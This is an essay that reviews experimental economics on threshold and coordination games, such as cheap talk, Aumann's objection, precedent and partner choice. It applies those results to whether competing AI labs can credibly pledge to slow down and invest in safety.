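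Playing in rounds seems to have helped because players could test one another with small sums. Under uncertainty, groups that gave more in the first round gave much more later (correlations of 0.72 with known odds and 0.78 with unknown odds). Their proposals predicted later giving less well, and with unknown odds had no significant relation to it. The group that raised the least, €26, gave €6 in the first round. Among groups with unknown odds, the one that raised the most, €118, gave €14 in the first round.

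Of these conditions, unknown odds most resemble what labs face, since there is no agreed probability distribution for where AI becomes dangerous. But the evidence that unknown odds are worse than known odds is mixed. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites one study that found no significant difference.

### Narrowing the range

The two mid-game announcements tested whether an early warning can help a group that began uncertain about the threshold. The wide warning, which left a $72 range for the threshold, had almost no effect. The narrow one, which left a $24 range, significantly raised contributions in the second half. It also raised the probability of avoiding catastrophe from 42 to 61 percent, but with only ten groups in each version, that difference could easily be due to chance.

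Even after the narrow warning, most groups raised less than the $132 ($22 per player) that would have removed all risk, and only two reached it. Groups raised $124 on average, almost exactly the amount at which Hurlstone and colleagues' model predicts self-interested players would stop. Players proposed totals close to $120, the middle of the range, which would have left an even chance of disaster. Hurlstone and colleagues add that in climate policy, the surest way to locate a threshold is to approach it, and by then it may be too late to turn back.

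Players can also look for the threshold themselves. In *You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025), pairs tried to fund a project whose cost was equally likely to be low enough for one player to cover or so high that both had to give everything. They succeeded 27 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 39 percent when each player could pay for a private signal that was right 90 percent of the time, and to 50 percent when each could also see whether the other had bought a signal, though not what it showed. Players gave more when they saw that their partner had bought a signal and less when they saw the partner hadn't, so they evidently took buying one as a sign of willingness to invest. By analogy, a lab might reassure its rivals somewhat just by letting them see that it tests for danger, even if it kept the results private.

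More information can reduce cooperation, as it did in an experiment by Deb and colleagues, cited by Stangenberg and Xu, with groups of four whose members faced different risks. In a theoretical model, Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, found that the option to learn the threshold made groups more successful when learning it cost a tenth as much as contributing, and less successful when it cost the same. Sharing the information with the whole group allowed cooperation to start at lower levels of risk. But it also let players rely on others to buy the information, and at low risk the buyers earned less than those who relied on them. That is a reason for labs or governments to pay jointly for research that measures AI danger, since a single lab may not find it worth the money.

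### What measurement could do for labs

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know where the safety threshold is, which is one reason they can agree to wait at it. Real labs are closer to the players who knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. They may all believe that a catastrophe is possible and would ruin them, yet each can reasonably think that its own extra month of testing is unlikely to prevent one. Better measurement of danger could therefore change the type of game labs are in, even if the stakes and their motives stayed the same. Publishing the measurements would also reduce the guesswork that global games describe.

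The chip calculation applies roughly to AI labs. Suppose avoiding disaster takes some unknown number of months of delay, combined across the labs, and a disaster would cost each lab the equivalent of 24 months' profit (an invented figure). If a month's delay costs a lab one month's profit, also an invented figure, delaying is worthwhile as long as the range of possible totals is narrower than 24 months.

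But the climate players paid into a common pot and, unlike labs, did not compete for a prize. If business lost to rivals raises the cost of a month's delay to four months' profit, the range has to be narrower than six months. Competing labs therefore need to know the danger more precisely than the climate players did, and if the prize is large enough, they will race even if they know the threshold.

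The common pot also let generous players make up for stingy ones. When pledges in the known-threshold game added up to fewer than 150 chips, players gave more than they had promised. Labs can't make up for one another in this way if the danger depends on the least careful lab, as in the minimum-effort game.

AI danger may also have no sharp threshold. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) showed in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* that the feasibility of cooperation depends strongly on how risk declines as contributions rise. If a group knows that each chip between 100 and 200 lowers the risk by one percentage point, its members have the same incentives as players who face a sharp threshold that could be anywhere in that range. If AI danger declines gradually with restraint, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma even if they can measure the danger perfectly.

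If there is a sharp threshold, knowing roughly where it is brings its own risk. Seven of the ten groups in Dannenberg and colleagues' known-threshold game raised exactly €120, leaving no margin. Labs that paced themselves just as precisely to a measured threshold would need the measurement to be right. They would also have to trust whoever made it, and a lab that wants to race has an incentive to report that the danger is remote. In Fernández Domingos and colleagues' model, random errors in the information players passed on did little harm, but false reports that no contributions were needed made groups fail more often until the sources of those reports were removed.

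## Communication: when promises change what groups do

Nearly all the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate game kept their pledges when they knew the threshold, but most broke them when the range of possible thresholds was widest. Economists call such pledges cheap talk because they are free to make and bind nobody. The players who kept their word were in a coordination game, while most of those who broke it were in a prisoner's dilemma.

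An AI company's promise to invest in safety is cheap talk unless breaking it has consequences. In theory, such promises need not change anything, even in a stag hunt. If everyone ignores messages, nobody has a reason to make them informative, so it makes sense to keep ignoring them. Every equilibrium of a game, including the bad ones, therefore remains an equilibrium when the players can talk first.

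### One message or two

The 1992 experiment in *Communication in coordination games* used a stag hunt with a critical belief of 80 percent. In some sessions nobody could send a message, in others one player in each pair announced a choice, and in others both announced at the same time. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports that in the last 11 of the 22 rounds, pairs reached the efficient equilibrium 0 percent of the time without messages, 53 percent with one message, and 90 percent with two. The claim in the original paper's summary that two-way messages always led to the efficient equilibrium is therefore slightly too strong.

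When only one player sends a message, the sender gets no promise in return, as they would if both players announced the efficient choice. A sender who announces the efficient choice should follow through only if the partner is at least 80 percent likely to make the same choice. In the first 11 rounds, partners did so 82 percent of the time, just above that threshold. As players gained experience, the share of efficient outcomes fell from 65 percent in the first half of the session to 53 percent in the second.

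If two equilibria favor different players, an announcement by one player settles which to play, but players who announce at the same time may name different ones. Labs that all wanted to slow down could have this problem if each proposed the safety standard that suited its own models.

### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that in many stag hunts a promise to cooperate contains no information. His example was this game:

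| | B makes the efficient choice | B makes the safe choice |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes the efficient choice** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A makes the safe choice** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose A doubts B and has decided to play safe. A earns 7 if B also plays safe and 8 if B makes the efficient choice, so A still wants B to expect cooperation. A will therefore promise to cooperate, just as a sincere player would, and the promise gives B no more reason to trust A. This problem did not arise in the 1992 experiment, because a player who intended to play safe earned 800 whatever the partner did and gained nothing by lying.

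AI labs stand to gain from false promises. In the two-lab stag hunt with the 87 percent threshold, a false promise that persuades the rival to invest raises a skimping lab's payoff from 2.5 to 4.8. That gain of 2.3 is nearly half of what each lab earns when both invest.

Aumann's argument changed John Harsanyi's mind. Harsanyi's theory with Reinhard Selten had put payoff dominance first, but by 1995 he had dropped it and relied on risk dominance alone.

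Joseph Farrell replied that the order of decisions matters. If A has already chosen an action and then picks a message, Aumann's argument is compelling. But if A sends the message first and expects B to believe it, A does best by keeping the promise, which earns 9 instead of 8. Farrell and Matthew Rabin call such a message self-committing. Aumann also required the sender to want the message believed only if it is true. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails even Farrell and Rabin's weaker test, because a player whose partner believes the promise does best by breaking it. In the two-lab stag hunt, a promise to invest narrowly passes that test, because a lab that has convinced its rival earns 5 by investing and 4.8 by skimping.

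### How the objection fared in the laboratory

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the objection with students in Manchester, who met a different partner in each of ten rounds. The researchers compared the 1992 game with one in which a player who played safe gained 200 points if the partner made the efficient choice. In both games, two players who made the efficient choice earned 1,000 each, and one who made it alone earned nothing. In the sessions with messages, both players announced a choice at the same time.

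| Safe choice alone | Both safe | Efficient outcome without messages | With messages | Agreements on the efficient choice that both players kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 800 | 2% | 70% | 137 of 148 |
| 900 | 700 | 5.5% | 18.5% | 32 of 130 |

Players announced the efficient choice more than 80 percent of the time in both games, so the difference came from what they did afterwards. In the second game, messages also increased the share of pairs whose choices didn't match from 27 percent to 47 percent. In each mismatch, the player who made the efficient choice earned nothing. The second game also has a higher critical belief (87.5 percent instead of 80), which may explain part of the result, although people played the two games almost identically without messages.

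In a third game, players had no motive to lie about their plans, but the group still settled on the safe equilibrium rather than the efficient one. Each player earned 900 if both played safe, and one who played safe alone earned only 700, so a player who intended to play safe wanted the partner to know it. Only about half the announcements were for the efficient choice. Clark and colleagues suspect that an extra 100 points was too little to tempt people away from the 900 they earned when both played safe.

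Charness ran a similar test in Barcelona and got very different results. One player in each pair filled in a paper form that began "I intend to play", and the other read it before choosing. Aumann's objection applied throughout, because a player who chose the safe option earned more if the partner made the efficient choice.

| Order of decisions | Senders who announced the efficient choice | Pairs in which both made it |
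|---|---|---|
| No message | None could | 16% |
| Message, then choice | 95% | 86% |
| Choice, then message | 82% | 38% |
| Message, then choice, in a prisoner's dilemma | 79% | 2% |

The first two rows pool three stag hunts, whose payoffs imply critical beliefs of 67, 86 and 88 percent. Thresholds this high usually keep players from coordinating when they can't communicate, but they made little difference with messages: pairs reached the efficient outcome 84, 88 and 86 percent of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders kept only seven of their 71 promises to cooperate, which shows that putting a promise in writing was not enough alone to make people keep it.

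The third row supports Farrell. When everyone knew that the sender had already chosen, only 57 percent of those who announced the efficient choice had made it. Results varied between groups of six. Two groups almost always made the efficient choice, two soon almost always played safe, and two remained mixed. By the most cautious statistical test, these groups did no better than groups without messages.

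The payoffs can't explain why the two teams' results differ so much. When Charness repeated the experiment with the payoffs from the second Manchester game, pairs reached the efficient outcome 84 percent of the time. The results may instead differ because two simultaneous messages are harder to interpret than one, because a handwritten note is more convincing than a line on a screen, or because students in Barcelona expected more of one another.

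Aumann was therefore wrong that self-serving promises can't affect behavior, since even in Manchester they made the efficient choice significantly more common. But people from the same university kept 93 percent of their agreements when nobody could gain by deceiving a partner and 25 percent when somebody could. Compared with players in either the Manchester or the Barcelona experiment, a lab has a stronger incentive to lie relative to its incentive to keep a promise. In the second Manchester game, a successful lie was worth 200 points, and a player whose partner trusted them gained 100 by keeping the promise, a ratio of 2 to 1. The ratio was 1 to 1 in Barcelona, and in the two-lab stag hunt it is 2.3 to 0.2, or more than 11 to 1.

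The order of decisions also matters for companies. Rivals have somewhat better reason to believe a lab's commitment to safety if the lab announces it before setting its research budget for the year. A lab that sets the budget first is in the same position as the senders who had already chosen.

Sjaak Hurkens showed in 1996 that if sending a message has even a tiny cost, one-way communication should lead to the sender's preferred equilibrium. Charness notes that discomfort at lying could serve as that cost. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) tried to increase this discomfort by asking players to sign an oath to tell the truth before they exchanged messages. Coordination rose by nearly 50 percent, senders told the truth more often, and receivers trusted them more. It is much less certain that signing an oath would have the same effect on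 a chief executive who answers to investors.

### Why one doubter can spoil a group's promises

*The effects of costless pre-play communication* (Blume and Ortmann, 2007) tested messages in larger groups. Groups of nine played eight rounds of either the minimum-effort game from 1990 or its companion, the median game, in which earnings depend on the group's middle choice. In the communication sessions, each person sent a number from 1 to 7 before each round, and everyone saw how many people had sent each number.

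| Game | Groups without messages in which most players ended at 7 | Groups with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-effort game | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median game | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

"Most players" is a lenient standard for the minimum-effort game, because a single low choice cuts everyone's pay. Earnings are a better measure. Nine people would have earned $10.40 each over the eight rounds if they had always chosen 7, and $5.60 each if they had always chosen 1. Groups without messages averaged $4.44. Groups with messages averaged $7.60, but only one of the eight earned the full $10.40, and two earned less than $5.60. Talk also made it possible to lose more by trusting people, and the lowest individual total, $2.00, was in a group with messages.

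Promises that are reliable enough for two players can be too unreliable for nine. In the first round of the minimum-effort game, 86 percent of players who announced 7 went on to choose it. If all nine members of a group announce 7 and each is 86 percent likely to choose it, the chance that a player's eight companions all do so is only about 30 percent. Choosing 7 instead of 6 raises a player's expected payoff only if that chance is above 50 percent, which requires each of the eight to be about 92 percent reliable.

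The median game depends far less on every player keeping their word. In the first round, 81 percent of the players who announced 7 chose it. At that rate, a player who chooses 7 can be more than 99 percent sure that at least four of the eight others will too, and those five choices are enough to make the median 7.

Announcements are also more informative in the median game, because players lose money by choosing a number far from the median. Someone who intends to choose 4 earns $1.05 if the median is 5 and $0.85 if it is 7, and so has no reason to encourage the group to choose 7. In the minimum-effort game, the same person earns $1.00 as long as nobody chooses below 4, and less if somebody does. Announcing 7 can therefore only help that person, so it is weak evidence of what they will choose.

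In the two groups that failed despite messages, many players announced 7 and then chose a lower number. Others announced 1 and chose 1, perhaps because they had given up on the group and didn't want to mislead it. One of these groups fell to the lowest effort, while almost everyone in the other settled on 4 or 5. Once people have seen a few high announcements followed by a low minimum, they have less reason to believe the next one.

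### Making sure that everyone has heard

In a group, a player deciding whether to trust a message also has to guess whether the others will trust it. It helps if the message is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher tested whether written advice helps groups coordinate. Groups of eight played ten rounds of the minimum-effort game and then left advice for the next group. Each player's pay depended partly on how much the next group earned. The advice led later groups to the efficient equilibrium only if every player received all of it and the experimenter also read it aloud. When players received the same advice on paper but nobody read it aloud, they struggled to coordinate.

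Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, got the same result with a recommendation from outside the group. In their Auckland experiment, each player got a sheet recommending the choice that was best for all, and knew that everyone else had the same sheet. Even so, in groups with fixed members the recommendation worked only when someone also read it aloud. Although the sheets had already told everyone what to do, hearing the message together may have convinced players that the others had taken it in. In groups whose members changed from round to round, even reading it aloud failed, and only a bonus for good performance produced coordination.

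Recommendations are more effective with two players. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit describe an experiment in which 98 percent of pairs followed a recommendation to play the best equilibrium, and another in which more than 90 percent did so even though the safe equilibrium was risk-dominant. Aumann's objection doesn't apply to an adviser who gains nothing from misleading the players. This is a reason to have a standards body or regulator, rather than a competing lab, name the level of caution labs should adopt. But the adviser can only tell labs what they should do, and has no private knowledge of what they intend.

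Groups may coordinate even better when members can see each other's choices than when they exchange promises. Deck and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, let players watch one another's choices as they made them. When each player could see all the others, almost all groups reached the efficient equilibrium. When players were arranged in a circle and each could see only their two neighbors, watching did not help at all. Labs that exchange information in pairs, through private agreements or staff who change jobs, may therefore gain much less than labs that all report to the same public register.

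### Announcements that become binding

Players can make announcements that are revisable at first and gradually become binding while they are still talking. This falls between cheap talk and a contract. *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment* (Avoyan and Ramos, 2023) tests it in a minimum-effort game. In theory, only the efficient outcome should occur. In the laboratory, players earned significantly more this way than with several forms of non-binding talk.

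If any announcement might be the last, a player who announces 7 takes some risk, because there may be no chance to revise it. The risk is small early on, since a player whom nobody follows can probably still back down. But a player who planned to choose 1 would have avoided that risk, so the others have more reason to follow. Once everyone has announced 7, nobody gains by changing. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model benefits in the same way from slowing down for a rival, because the move is visible and carries only a small risk when the leader can speed up again.

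Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia (2016), in *Bidding with money or action plans?*, had people compete for places in the minimum-effort game by proposing effort levels, with places going to the highest proposals. Groups consistently reached the efficient outcome when winners had to carry out their proposals. When winners could revise them afterwards, only some groups did, because anyone could then propose a high effort without being held to it.

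To see why binding proposals work, suppose there are places for half the candidates and all of them propose 4. Each has an even chance of a place worth 100 points, for an average of 50. A candidate who proposes 5 is sure of a place and earns 90, losing 10 points to wasted extra effort. The others have the same incentive, so proposals rise until everyone proposes 7.

The idea came from Russia's 2012 allocation of mobile phone licenses, which the government based partly on operators' commitments to invest. A government could likewise reserve large public contracts for the labs that accept the strictest safety conditions. The comparison has an important limit, because candidates who lost in the experiment left the game, whereas a lab that loses a contract can keep building AI.

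### Paying to show what one expects

People can also reveal their expectations by what they are willing to pay. In 1993 Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil auctioned the right to play the median game before each round. Groups then converged strongly on the efficient equilibrium, whereas earlier groups had stayed at their first median.

Players can use the price of a place to work out what the others expect. In the median game, each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7, $1.20 if everyone chooses 6, and so on down. A person who pays $1.25 for a place will lose money unless the median is 7. The nine people who paid that price can work out that the others must also expect 7, so each does best by choosing it. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction, because players infer what others will do next from what those others have just given up.

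Charness reports another possible explanation from Jack Ochs, an economist who reviewed this research. Auctions sell places to the people who value them most, and those are the optimists. The winners might have coordinated well even if they had learned nothing from the price. A costly gesture by an AI lab can change the industry if it persuades doubtful rivals, but if it only identifies the labs that were going to be careful anyway, the doubtful ones will still be competing with them.

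An experiment by Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer avoids some of this difficulty. Partway through the median game, they changed the payoffs so that players would lose money unless the group coordinated on a high median. Groups moved to better equilibria when everyone knew about the change, but the median stayed the same when each player knew only about their own payoffs. Players apparently expected one another to avoid choices that were certain to lose money, but could use that expectation only when they knew the others faced the same loss.

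Auction prices do less to improve coordination when payoffs depend on the lowest effort in the group. Sherstyuk and colleagues found that auctioning places in the minimum-effort game raised effort, but the winners overbid and lost money. They cite an experiment by Fan and Kwasnica in which an auction failed to produce the efficient equilibrium, although its price accurately predicted how well the group would do. A high price shows that bidders are generally optimistic, which is enough to keep the median effort steady, but one mistaken or nervous winner can still lower the minimum.

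### Questions to put to a company's pledge

These experiments suggest five things to ask about any pledge by an AI company, including those of 2026 to slow down.

1. Is it specific? Rivals need to know which action to expect and when they could say that the company had broken its word. Clark and colleagues suggest that people would read "I want you to choose" quite differently from "I intend to choose". A chief executive who says that the industry should be more careful has made only the first kind of statement. A promise to test every new model for three months before using it internally is of the second kind.

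2. Can all the labs see it, and do they know that the others have seen it? A private assurance from one chief executive to another may help those two. It does nothing for a third lab, whose decision may depend on what it thinks the first two believe.

3. Have all the labs that matter made it? With two labs in a stag hunt, one fully credible pledge can be enough, because the other lab then wants to invest as well. In a group where the least careful lab decides the outcome, one pledge changes little. With six labs and a critical belief of 50 percent, if one of a lab's five rivals becomes completely certain to invest, the reliability needed of the other four falls only from 87 percent to 84. If four of the five are certain, even odds on the last one are enough.

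4. What would breaking it cost? In the two-lab stag hunt with the 87 percent threshold, a lab that loses more than 1.3 by breaking its pledge does best to invest whatever its rival does. The loss could be a fine, a canceled contract or the resignation of researchers who joined because of the pledge. A smaller loss still lowers the critical belief.

5. Would the company make the same pledge if it were planning to skimp? This is Aumann's test, and general statements of principle fail it. So do calls for regulation that a company expects never to pass, and promises to do what it was going to do anyway. A company that meant to race would be much less willing to give outside evaluators permanent access to its unreleased models, because they would discover the plan. An honest company gives up some secrecy by letting them in, while a dishonest one also gives up the lead it hoped to gain, and that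 difference is what makes the offer informative.

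## Precedent: how groups keep, lose and recover good outcomes

A precedent is a past outcome that players have seen and that shapes what they expect of one another next, even if they can't talk. In a coordination game, it can therefore determine which equilibrium the group reaches. For AI labs, any promise that a company has visibly kept or broken could have this effect.

### The pull of the first round

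The strongest evidence comes from the nine-person median game, in which no group's median ever moved from its starting point. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) concluded in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* that the "historical accident of the initial median" determined the equilibrium.

The experiments used three sets of payoffs. In the main version, players earned more when the median was high and lost money for being far from it. In the second, everyone who missed the median earned the same amount. The third removed the reward for a high median, so all seven equilibria paid equally. Crawford reports that 15 percent of players began by choosing 7 in the main version and 52 percent in the second. The payoffs therefore influenced where groups started, but not whether they moved afterwards.

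Suppose everyone in the main version chooses 4 and earns $1.00. No player can shift the median alone, so one who moves to 5 earns $0.95 and one who moves to 7 earns $0.55. If five players moved to 5 together, each of them would earn $1.10.

"Accident" may be the wrong word, however. Cautious people are likely to start low and stay low even if the first result has no influence on them. To separate the two explanations, Al-Ubaydli randomized the precedent in *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past?* (2011). Seven players each chose between an efficient option and a safe one, and saw the median choice after each round. In some sessions, four of the seven were computers that all made the same choice, picked at random, so they fixed the median for two rounds. The computers then left, and the three people played one last round together. In the other sessions, all seven players were human, and six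 of them split into two groups of three for the last round.

| Who set the precedent | Groups that kept a good precedent | Groups that kept a bad precedent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Computers, at random | 9 of 9 | 3 of 10 |

Seven of the ten groups that chance had put in the bad outcome left it as soon as they could. Al-Ubaydli attributes part of the difference to attitudes to risk, since people who began with the safe choice were more averse to gambling in a separate test. But players can also learn about one another from a median that people set. These players knew that computers had set theirs, so they had little reason to take a bad result as a warning about one another.

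Both explanations suggest that a race is easier to stop if outside pressure started it. If a government had pushed the labs to race, each lab could still believe that its rivals would prefer restraint, but their having raced by choice would be evidence against that belief.

### Carrying a habit into a different game

Labs never face the same choice twice, because each generation of models brings new dangers and new costs. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio included this kind of variation in their stag hunts by changing the safe payoff from game to game. They also scrambled the labels and positions of the two choices. When a group did settle on a convention, it was to make the efficient choice.

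After hearing Van Huyck present this result, the economist David Cooper bet him $5 that such a group would not also succeed in the minimum-effort game. *Coordination and Transfer* (Cooper and Van Huyck, 2017) reports that two groups of eight learned to make the efficient choice in the stag hunts, but both quickly fell to the lowest effort when they then played the minimum-effort game. If each person follows the convention 80 percent of the time, a single partner is fairly reliable, but all seven others in the eight-player game follow it at the same time only 21 percent of the time.

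In a later, easier test, players again chose numbers from 1 to 7 after the stag hunts, but each tried to match the number at a particular rank among the other seven players' choices, such as the lowest or the fourth lowest. The rank changed at random from round to round. People who had played the stag hunts chose higher numbers than people who had not, and those from groups that had settled on the efficient choice chose the highest. Their play at the start of the stag hunts predicted little, so the improvement seems to come from what they learned together rather than from some groups having more trusting members.

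Experience can also make coordination worse. Among players who had not played the stag hunts, those who faced a random mix of ranks ended up choosing lower numbers than those who kept the same rank throughout. The gap was largest in the easiest versions, where a few low choices by others do no damage. Players relied too much on their experience of the hard rounds when playing the easy ones. By analogy, a lab that sees rivals break a very demanding promise may stop trusting them to keep an easy one.

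Other experiments suggest that the order in which groups play different games matters. In 2005 Giovanna Devetag had groups begin with a critical-mass game, in which an option pays off once enough people choose it. Groups usually coordinate well in that game, and most then carried efficient play into the minimum-effort game. Cooper and Van Huyck describe a similar result by Cason, Savikhin and Sheremeta. Playing the median game first raised effort in the minimum-effort game, but playing the minimum-effort game first had no such effect on the median game. When people played both at once, neither game had much effect on the other.

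The most hopeful result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone should not produce cooperation. *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency* (Knez and Camerer, 2000) found that players who had coordinated well in a minimum-effort game cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma afterwards. Both games offered seven choices, so players may have thought the old habit fit the new game. *Improving Coordination and Cooperation Through Competition* (Myung, 2009) found the same link, though groups that coordinate well may also contain more cooperative people.

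Duffy and Fehr (2017), in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, found no transfer of precedent between games. Their players met anonymous, randomly chosen partners in a repeated stag hunt and then a repeated prisoner's dilemma, or in the reverse order. Efficient play in the stag hunt did not lead to cooperation in the dilemma, even though repetition made cooperation a possible equilibrium. These players had a precedent only about the group as a whole, whereas Knez and Camerer's players, who were in pairs or groups of three, had one about particular people. Labs are closer to Knez and Camerer's players because they know which companies they are dealing with.

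Encouragingly, Duffy and Fehr also found that defection in the prisoner's dilemma did not spoil later play in the stag hunt. If regulation or better evidence of danger turned the labs' dilemma into a stag hunt, years of racing might hurt later coordination less than one would fear, because rivals could attribute the racing to the old payoffs.

### Growing a group slowly

Weber tested whether large groups can coordinate if they start small and grow slowly, as firms do when newcomers learn the firm's practices from its founders. The full groups had 12 members and played the minimum-effort game with every payoff 40 cents lower than in the 1990 experiment. If all players chose 7, each earned $0.90, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 lost $0.30.

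Five groups began with all 12 members and played 12 rounds, and the minimum fell to 1 in all five. Another 12 groups played 22 rounds, starting with two people and growing to 12 on a schedule that all members knew from the start. The pair played alone for five or six rounds, then with a third member for two or four. The other nine joined over the next eight or nine rounds, almost always one at a time, which left four or five rounds with all 12.

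In nine of the growing groups, the people waiting to join sat in the room and saw the minimum after each round. In the other three, they waited in another room and joined without knowing what had happened. Averaging Weber's figures across groups gives these minimums:

| Players in the group | Newcomers had seen the record (9 groups) | Newcomers had not (3 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
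| 3 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| 7 to 11 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

Results varied widely around the average. Three of the nine groups that grew slowly with informed newcomers kept the fully efficient minimum of 7 up to 12 members, which no group that started large did. At 12 members, three others had a minimum of 1, and the remaining three had minimums of 3, 4 and 5. When each group counts as a single observation, the difference between these nine groups and those that started large is not statistically significant at the usual level.

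Newcomers who hadn't seen the group's record did much more damage. In each of the three groups that included them, at least six of the ten newcomers chose a number below 7 in their first round, and the minimum was 1 by the time the group had eight members. Weber's model of learning explains why. A newcomer who has seen the record starts from their own guess and moves partway toward the last minimum, while one who hasn't just plays their guess. The existing members know this, so they also become less sure of the outcome, and some lower their choices in advance.

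Growth was risky even with a visible record. The minimum fell 34 times in the growing groups, and 24 of those falls came in a round when someone had just joined. In one group, the minimum dropped by one each time the group grew. After a while, several members came to expect the drop and lowered their choices before the newcomer had done anything. They had formed a precedent about what happens when the group grows, as well as about which number to choose.

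Weber then let one participant in each of four other groups act as manager and decide how fast the group grew. All four managers expanded too quickly at first, and the minimum fell. Two of them started again with a small group, expanded more slowly and reached 12 members with minimums of 6 and 7. These are only two cases, but they did better than most of the groups that grew on a fixed schedule, perhaps because a manager can wait for coordination to recover before adding anyone else.

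Groups can also grow without a manager. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, players could leave their group or merge it with another, and larger groups could earn more. Large, efficient groups formed in most communities. They grew from small "seed" groups whose members made the highest effort and did not overreact when someone occasionally did less.

### Recovering after a collapse

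Weber's method doesn't help a group that is already large and failing. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper studied that problem in 2006 with groups of four. They began with payoffs that made coordination very difficult, then raised the reward for coordinating on high effort. Effort rose, and when they later restored the original payoffs, it stayed above its earlier level. Cooper and Van Huyck describe this as a lasting benefit of having once coordinated well.

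A calculation with the 1990 payoffs shows how a temporary bonus can have a permanent effect. Raising one's choice by a step costs 10 cents and returns 20 if the three others go at least as high. The step pays if each of the others is about 79 percent likely to do so. Doubling the return to 40 cents lowers that threshold to 63 percent, so moderately confident people start to choose higher numbers. If several good rounds then make them 90 percent sure of each other, higher choices still pay after the bonus ends, because 90 percent is well above the original 79.

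The same reasoning applies to the two-lab stag hunt with the 87 percent threshold. If a government temporarily took 1 from a lab that skimped alone and gave 1 to a lab that invested alone, the threshold would drop to 20 percent and both labs would probably invest. When the scheme ended, they would keep investing if each had become 90 percent sure the other would invest, but would return to skimping if they were only 80 percent sure. The scheme should therefore last until the labs trust each other enough, which may take longer than a government plans for.

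Whether good behavior outlasts the help also depends on what it cost people while the help was in place. The large groups of 1990 that chose 7 while effort was free fell to the lowest effort level once its cost returned. Those groups were three to four times the size of Brandts and Cooper's, and their members had learned very little about one another, because choosing 7 when it is free doesn't show that a person will choose it when it isn't. A safety standard that labs would have met anyway is a weak precedent for the same reason.

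In a 2007 study, *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper found that managers' messages to employees did more than money to get groups out of coordination failure. Devetag and Ortmann note that the content of the messages mattered, which fits the earlier evidence that specific announcements work better than general ones. A regulator or standards body could play the manager's role among AI labs, though it would have less control over what the labs earn.

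### Choosing one's partners

Outcomes improved most when players could refuse to deal with one another. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) had groups of 8 and 24 play 30 rounds with the 1990 payoffs, converted into points. Some groups played the ordinary minimum-effort game. In the others, each player chose an effort and named the partners they wanted, and two players were linked only if both agreed. A player's payoff depended on the lowest effort among their own partners and shrank in proportion to the number of people they were not linked with.

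| Group size | Could choose partners | Groups | Average effort | Average minimum | Earnings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 8 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 61% |
| 8 | Yes | 10 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 88% |
| 24 | No | 3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 48% |
| 24 | Yes | 3 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 78% |

These are averages over all 30 rounds. The groups of 8 started at similar effort levels, averaging 5.7 in the first round without partner choice and 6.0 with it. By the end, about 30 percent of players without partner choice chose 7. With partner choice, nearly everyone chose 7 from the fourth round on, and nine of the ten groups reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds.

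Groups reached high effort because players could exclude careless partners. Players almost never dropped a partner whose effort had been at least as high as their own, but they dropped their lowest-effort partner 38.5 percent of the time. In 72 percent of those cases, the excluded player chose a higher effort in the next round, so most exclusions were short. In the groups of 24, the share of possible links in use fell from 88 percent in the first round to 59 percent in the third, then climbed above 97 percent. By then players were almost as fully linked as in the ordinary game, where effort reliably falls to the lowest level, but they were choosing the highest.

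If seven people in a group of eight choose 7 and one chooses 1, a player at 7 who keeps all seven partners earns 10 points. By dropping the one who chose 1, that player earns six-sevenths of the full 130 points, or about 111. The player who chose 1 earns 70 if the others stay and nothing if they all leave, so exclusion puts pressure on careless players as well as protecting careful ones.

Exclusion would give AI labs little protection, because a catastrophe caused by a rival could harm them even if they had kept that rival out of their agreement. Suppose that in the same example the lowest effort still affected everyone's earnings, whether or not they were partners with the player who made it. Dropping the careless player would then punish that player without protecting the careful ones, and it would cut a careful player's earnings from 10 points to about 9.

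Such punishment might still work. In the groups of 8, about half of people's decisions to drop a partner lowered their own earnings in that round. But the excluded player lost income with every dropped link, whereas a lab outside an agreement keeps its customers and may win more while its rivals hold back. The members would have to withhold something the lab needs. Withholding shared safety research or access to a joint testing body might be enough for a small developer. A leading lab would probably miss large government contracts more, and only governments can withhold those.

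### Building an agreement in stages

Together, these experiments support starting a safety agreement with the two or three labs that trust each other most. When one lab's failure spoils the outcome for everyone, each lab needs more confidence in every other member as the group grows. Two labs that have kept their promises for a year have had time to build the extra confidence they need to add a third. Six labs starting an agreement together need even more confidence on the first day, with no record to base it on.

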